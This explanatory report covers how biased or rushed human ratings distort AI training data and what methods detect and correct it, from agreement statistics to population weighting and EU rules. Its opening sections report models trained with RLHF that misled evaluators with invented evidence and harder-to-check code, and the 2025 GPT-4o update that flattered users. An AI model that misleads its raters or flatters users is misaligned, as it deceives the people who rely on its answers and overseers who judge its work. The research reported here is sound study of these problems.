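Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a small language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each one. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could check people's judgements against them.

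The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model that had learned from general votes on chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This roughly imitated how the students checked code.

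| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the question-answering models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

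These results may not hold up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They call their evidence "not comprehensive", since they reran only one of the settings. It remains plausible that ordinary RLHF teaches chatbots to mislead raters, but the original study is no longer good evidence for it.

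The bugs affected the training, so they don't explain why evaluators accepted more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers to reading questions before training began. The evaluators were experienced readers and earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for an incorrect one, but they had only three minutes, which was too little time to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

### Volunteered ratings and the GPT-4o update

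Most of the raters discussed so far were paid. Users who click a thumbs-up choose when to respond, and they usually rate answers to their own questions. In April 2025, this kind of feedback contributed to a well-known failure of preference training.

On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their ideas so readily that the company began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first public explanation that month, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

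In a longer account in early May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. Its routine evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

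Shapira and colleagues say such accounts are consistent with their theory, but point out that the accounts don't show which part of the training caused the problem. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up data.

Voluntary ratings can favour flattery even when users are no more satisfied with it. Suppose a flattering reply and a corrective reply each go to 10,000 users, and each satisfies 70 per cent of them. Of the satisfied users, 3 per cent click thumbs-up after flattery but only 1 per cent do so after a correction, because few people are eager to applaud being corrected. Of the dissatisfied users, 2 per cent click thumbs-down in both cases. The flattering reply then gets 210 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, or 78 per cent approval, while the corrective reply gets 70 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, or 54 per cent. All the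 ratings are sincere, but approval differs because satisfied users were more likely to rate the flattering reply.

Reporting bias can add to this, because a click records how a user feels at that moment. Someone who learns a month later that the advice was bad is unlikely to go back and change the rating. Users also rate answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. Experiments with hired raters may therefore be a poor guide to what chatbots learn from thumbs-up data. Chandna and colleagues likewise stress that the two kinds of feedback differ in important ways.

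After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and would hold back a model over behaviour problems even if user trials looked good. It also uses paid raters, including the Project Lily contractors, to counter sycophancy. They rate replies in other people's conversations, so they have less reason than the user to enjoy the flattery, but they still have to judge when the warmth OpenAI asks for becomes flattery.

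## Methods for detecting and correcting rater bias

Testing a finished chatbot for sycophancy, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update, finds a bias only after raters have put it into the data. Developers can also act before, during and after they collect labels. The early steps matter most for reporting bias, because developers can't use later calculations to distinguish false labels from true ones without outside information.

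### Before collection

A developer first has to choose the target population, meaning the people whose judgements the labels should represent. In their 2024 paper on survey methods, Eckman and colleagues mention two candidates, the people who regularly use a model and the people it affects, and leave the choice open. These groups can be very different if, for example, a few thousand recruiters use a hiring tool that rejects a million applicants.

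Recruiting a random sample of the target population would remove selection bias among raters. Survey organisations attempt this with appeals to public service, small gifts and repeated reminders. Eckman and colleagues doubt that it would work for labelling, because many people have no interest in the job. Developers could instead use varied examples and regular feedback to train raters to label more similarly, so that it matters less who takes the job. But training is expensive, and when labels record opinions, it removes differences the developer may have wanted to measure.

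Pretesting catches questions that raters misunderstand. Survey researchers may spend weeks or months testing and revising a question until most people understand it the same way. They then run a small trial to see how long people take and how often they answer "don't know". Eckman and colleagues recommend simple wording, with definitions in the question itself, because people seldom open links to them. On the screen OpenAI used for InstructGPT, three questions had extra information behind links or pop-ups. Pretesting doesn't help with raters who understand a question but give a false answer to save work.

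Showing each rater the posts in a different random order spreads out the effect of one post on the next, but it doesn't remove a general drift in how raters judge. If raters flag fewer posts as they tire, the overall share of flagged posts will still be too low.

Developers can reduce omissions by explicitly asking raters for the missing information. Asking for longer text isn't enough, because raters may just add more of the same kind of detail, as in the 50-word captions that contained no negations. Explicit instructions also don't fix gaps that the developer hasn't thought of.

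### During collection

Giving raters some items twice shows how often they contradict themselves. Chew and colleagues need such repeats to separate a rater's stable tendencies from momentary slips. If a rater slips on one yes-or-no question in ten, independently each time, their two answers will differ on 18 per cent of repeated items. Repeats don't reveal errors that a rater makes both times, such as misreading the same slang. They also need to be far apart, or raters may remember their first answer.

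Hidden items with known answers can catch raters who are guessing or haven't understood the task. Suppose a project hides ten yes-or-no items and requires at least eight correct answers. A rater who guesses has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, compared with 93 per cent for a rater who is right nine times out of ten. The method works best for factual questions. If the "known" answer to whether a joke is offensive is just the designer's opinion, the project will remove careful raters who disagree.

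In a 2026 course, Eckman and colleagues recommend that raters pass a test before they start and report ambiguous instructions early, while the developer monitors agreement and revises the instructions. They contrast this with the common practice of sending raters a PDF of instructions and checking quality only at the end. Developers who revise instructions should record which version each label followed, since a revision can change what the label means.

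Timing records can reveal raters who click through too quickly to read. In surveys, messages asking respondents who rushed to slow down worked without making more people quit. But time spent is a poor guide to accuracy, so timing is better for choosing which labels to check than for deciding which to delete. Recording time and mouse movements also raises privacy concerns.

A log of skipped items and refused jobs makes selection bias easier to investigate. The developer can check whether raters skip posts in one dialect more often and ask other raters to label a random sample of the skipped posts. The log won't identify a rater who avoids extra work by marking an offensive post as harmless, because the rater did label that post.

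### What agreement statistics miss

Developers often judge a dataset by how far its raters agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who mark nearly every post as harmless will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two raters and with missing labels.

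Low kappa can be a sign of careless raters, vague instructions or a real difference of opinion, and the number alone doesn't show which. High kappa is easier to misread. Suppose two raters judge 1,000 posts, 100 of which contain a harmless slang word that resembles an insult. Of the other 900, both flag the same 180, and each flags 20 that the other doesn't. Kappa for the full set depends on whether the raters understand the slang.

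| Who misreads the slang | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters | 96% | 0.90 |
| One rater | 86% | 0.63 |
| Neither rater | 96% | 0.88 |

When both raters misread the slang, at least a third of each rater's flags are wrong, yet kappa is slightly higher than when both understand it. Replacing one of them with someone who knows the word improves the labels but lowers kappa to 0.63. A manager who keeps only the raters who agree with their colleagues might therefore dismiss the rater who understands the slang.

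Kappa can also be low when raw agreement is high. If two raters each flag 20 of 1,000 posts as offensive but have only five flagged posts in common, they agree on 97 per cent of posts and kappa is 0.23. Kappa is more informative here because the raters mostly disagree about which posts are offensive.

### Dawid–Skene estimation

A majority vote counts every rater equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how accurate each rater is and gives the better ones more influence, without needing to know the right answers. For a yes-or-no label such as "offensive", it works as follows:

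1. Give each post a provisional probability of being offensive, equal to the share of its raters who flagged it.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate two rates for each rater: the share of offensive posts they flag (sensitivity) and the share of harmless posts they pass (specificity). A post with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of an offensive post and 0.2 of a harmless one.
3. Recalculate each post's probability from its labels and the raters' estimated rates.
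4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

probability that a post is offensive = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the estimated share of offensive posts, a is the chance of getting the raters' labels if the post is offensive, and b is the chance of getting them if it is harmless. Suppose p is 0.3. One rater with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 labels the post offensive, and two raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 label it harmless. Then a is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144, and b is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The probability that the post is offensive is (0.3 × 0.144) / (0.3 × 0.144 + 0.7 × 0.036), or about 0.63, so the accurate rater outweighs the other two.

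Multiplying the raters' rates assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If two raters misread the slang in the earlier example and a third doesn't, the first step labels the slang posts offensive. The method then estimates that the third rater missed about a third of the offensive posts, and gives less weight to the only rater who understood the slang. The original labels aren't enough to correct this error, but labels from someone who knows the dialect could be.

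The method also needs enough labels from each person to estimate their rates. Liu and colleagues, who compared groups of raters on Wikipedia comments, propose a version that starts from the average rates for a rater's demographic groups and adjusts them as that person's labels come in. It trains a classifier at the same time and uses the classifier's prediction for each comment in place of p. They report that it recovers true labels more accurately than competing methods.

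Dawid–Skene estimation assumes that each comment has one true label. If older raters flag more comments because they define toxicity more strictly, the model treats the difference as error. The method therefore suits factual questions on which raters make mistakes independently. It doesn't correct for who took part or which comments raters skipped.

### Inverse-probability weighting in practice

Counting each label as one divided by its inclusion probability can undo selection bias, as the earlier arithmetic showed. In practice the developer rarely knows these probabilities and has to estimate them in three steps:

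1. Record the traits of everyone or everything that could have entered the dataset, including those that didn't.
2. Fit a model that predicts inclusion from those traits.
3. Divide one by each predicted probability and use the result as a weight in training.

Researchers can use a log of skipped posts to train a model that predicts whether raters will label a post. If raters skip long posts, the model will learn this, and the long posts that do have labels will get more weight. But if raters skip posts because they are offensive, and no recorded feature distinguishes those posts from harmless ones, both kinds will get the same weight and the bias will remain.

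Developers seldom have a list of everyone who could have become a rater, so they compare the rater pool with official population figures. In one common method, raking, the developer weights the raters so that men and women match their shares of the population, then adjusts the weights to do the same for age groups. The second adjustment changes the shares of men and women, so the developer repeats both steps until all the shares match. Another method, multilevel regression and poststratification, uses a statistical model to estimate each subgroup's view, then averages the estimates, weighting each by the subgroup's share of the population.

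Weighting makes results less precise, and it can't correct for a group that has no raters. Suppose a group makes up half the population but only 10 of 100 raters. Each of those 10 needs a weight of 5, and each of the other 90 gets 0.56. The 100 raters then provide only as much information as 36 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights).

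According to Eckman and colleagues, weights reduce bias only if they use the traits that influence both who takes the work and how they label, and these traits may be beliefs that no census records. The weights will also be wrong if raters give false answers about their age or education, and weighting does not correct false labels.

### Copying under-represented labels with PAIR

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a simple form of weighting. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. Instead of changing the training software, the developer copies labels from under-represented groups until the groups have the right proportions. Each group's weight is

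weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the raters

The developer multiplies all the weights by the same constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each label that many times.

To test PAIR, the researchers simulated a population with two equally common types of person. Type A is less likely to call a tweet offensive and type B more likely. They started with the 3,000 tweets from the experiment on screen layouts and randomly chose 12 of the 15 real labels for each tweet. The starting probability was the share of those 12 labels that were "offensive". They subtracted a fixed amount for type A and added the same amount for type B, keeping the result between 0 and 100 per cent. The amount ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. They then drew simulated labels from these probabilities.

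The table shows the four datasets. The last column gives the average chance of an "offensive" label for a tweet whose chance starts at 50 per cent, when the shift is 30 points.

| Dataset | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Average chance of "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced, 9 labels | 6 | 3 | 40% |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 | 35% |
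| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each included twice | 50% |

The researchers applied PAIR to the unbalanced dataset with nine labels per tweet. Type A raters supplied two-thirds of those labels but make up half the population, so their labels get a weight of 0.75, while type B labels get 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the researchers copied every type B label once.

The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on 2,000 of the tweets in each dataset, used 500 to tune it and tested it on the other 500. They did this five times with different random starting points and averaged the results. The main measure was calibration error, the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of the 12 original raters who had flagged the tweet.

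PAIR worked for offensive language. In models trained on the unbalanced datasets, calibration error grew with the size of the shift. It did not grow in models trained on the representative or adjusted datasets, and those models had similar errors. Scores for yes-or-no decisions hardly differed between the four datasets, so a developer who checked only those decisions would have missed the calibration problem. It matters to anyone who uses the predicted probabilities or changes the decision threshold.

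For hate speech, PAIR did not improve calibration on the full set of tweets. With shifts of 10 to 20 points, the model trained on representative labels had the largest error. The researchers suspect that hate speech was too rare for their design. If none of the original raters called a tweet hateful, type A's rate can't go below zero, while type B's rises to 20 per cent with a 20-point shift. The representative dataset then averages 10 per cent and the unbalanced ones 5 to 7 per cent, which is closer to the original zero. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the adjusted dataset also averages 10 per cent and its model had a smaller error than the representative one. Chance may have contributed, since the researchers drew each dataset only once.

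When they repeated the experiment with only the tweets that had divided the original raters (between 40 and 60 per cent saying yes), the limits at 0 and 100 no longer mattered. PAIR again improved calibration for offensive language and showed signs of improving it for hate speech too. These sets were small, with 267 and 360 tweets.

The experiment shows that copying labels can repair an imbalance when the developer knows exactly which trait causes it. In the simulation, a rater's type was the only source of bias, and the researchers knew everyone's type and each type's share of the population. In a real project, developers would need traits that predict the labels, accurate answers from raters about those traits, and reliable population figures for them. Copying also adds no new opinions. If the three type B raters for a tweet happen to be unusual, PAIR counts their views twice.

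### Models that predict each rater separately

Developers can also train a model to predict each rater's answer instead of a single answer weighted across groups. One common design has shared layers that process the text and a small final layer for each rater. Each label updates the shared layers and the final layer for the rater who gave it. The model then predicts how each rater would respond to a new post, and the developer can average the predictions, weight them to match a population, or report how much they differ.

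This preserves minority views that a majority vote would remove. For the phrase that offended a fifth of raters in the earlier example, the model can predict that a fifth will object. The developer can also change the target population later by changing the weights, without retraining the model.

But a separate layer for each rater requires many labels from each, and many projects have raters who contribute only a few. The model also reproduces each rater's habits, including careless ones, and can't predict the views of a group that never took part. Chew and colleagues suggest checking where disagreement comes from before choosing a method. Combining the labels into one answer makes sense if most disagreement comes from difficult items, while separate predictions are more suitable if raters differ in stable ways.

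### The dispute over whose judgement to use

Researchers disagree about what these corrections should aim for. Survey researchers usually want raters who represent a population. That suits questions of value, such as whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, because no profession has special authority to answer them. For factual questions, a representative sample can be a poor choice. If many people don't know that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, a model trained on their labels will learn their mistake. Eckman and colleagues accept in their course that expertise matters more than representativeness for specialised tasks.

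Many tasks involve both facts and values. When a patient asks a chatbot about a diagnosis, doctors can best judge whether the reply is accurate, but patients may be better judges of whether it is clear and kind. A developer can ask the two groups separate questions, but still has to decide how much accuracy, if any, to give up for a kinder reply. Even simple perception can vary between populations. Eckman and colleagues cite a study in which American raters were more likely than Indian raters to see a bird in ambiguous pictures.

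A practical objection to representative raters is that the three or so people who label each item in a large project can't represent a country. Eckman and colleagues argue that training requires the population's views to be represented across the whole dataset, not for every item. This is reasonable if the model can learn from many similar posts, but it doesn't make the three labels on a particular test post representative of how the population would label it.

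Proportional representation can also leave small groups with almost no influence. If 2 per cent of the population belongs to a minority, a random group of 12 raters will include nobody from it 78 per cent of the time. A developer could deliberately recruit more raters from the minority for posts about its members, or give their judgements extra weight. Statistics can show how each choice changes the labels, but someone has to decide whose judgements should count and how much.

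### What researchers disclose about raters

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers report them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, June 2026) audited 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers described 2,667 tasks in which people labelled, rated or wrote something. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the details, and its answers matched a carefully checked set about as well as two people's answers matched each other.

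Papers gave the source of the raters for 90.4 per cent of tasks and the number of items for 86.0 per cent. They released guidelines for only 34.1 per cent, mentioned raters' language proficiency for 24.0 per cent and described rater training for 18.7 per cent. They stated the raters' level of expertise for about 47 per cent of all tasks. The audit's figure for expertise, 86.5 per cent, is misleadingly high because it also includes tasks that Gemini judged to need no expertise.

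Reporting improved over the period, but personal details remained rare:

| Detail in the paper | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, or that the work was unpaid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Outside researchers could therefore rarely use PAIR or a similar method on these datasets, even for age or gender. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech, where raters' backgrounds matter most, didn't report substantially more detail overall. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than those that built datasets.

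In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the conferences and journal in the audit, introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and raters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and progress was slower after the checklist was introduced than before. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

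The true rates may be lower still, because the audit covered only papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human labelling or evaluation. Some details were also hard to extract reliably. The human checkers' agreement on whether papers gave raters' national origin was worse than chance, because so few papers did. A missing detail doesn't prove that researchers neglected it, and the audit didn't examine the private datasets behind commercial chatbots.

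### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

*Article 10* of the EU's AI Act, published by the European Commission, will require developers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and test data for bias. These systems include certain tools for hiring and for deciding who gets public services. Developers must manage the data in a way that suits the system's purpose. The article specifically covers where the data come from, how people label and clean them, and what the developer assumes they measure.

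Developers must also take steps to detect, prevent and correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The data should be relevant and "sufficiently representative", according to a summary by datos.gob.es, the Spanish government's open-data site. Article 10 doesn't specify how many raters a project needs or whether they should be experts or members of the public. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, so much of the preference data in this field will fall outside Article 10 unless a developer uses it for a high-risk system.

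These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management. The amending law dates from 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

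The amendment also makes it easier to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, health or political opinions, to check for bias. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, developers of high-risk systems may process such data in exceptional cases, if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, with the same safeguards. This could arguably allow a developer to record raters' political opinions to weight their labels, but the developer would have to show that less sensitive data wouldn't be enough.
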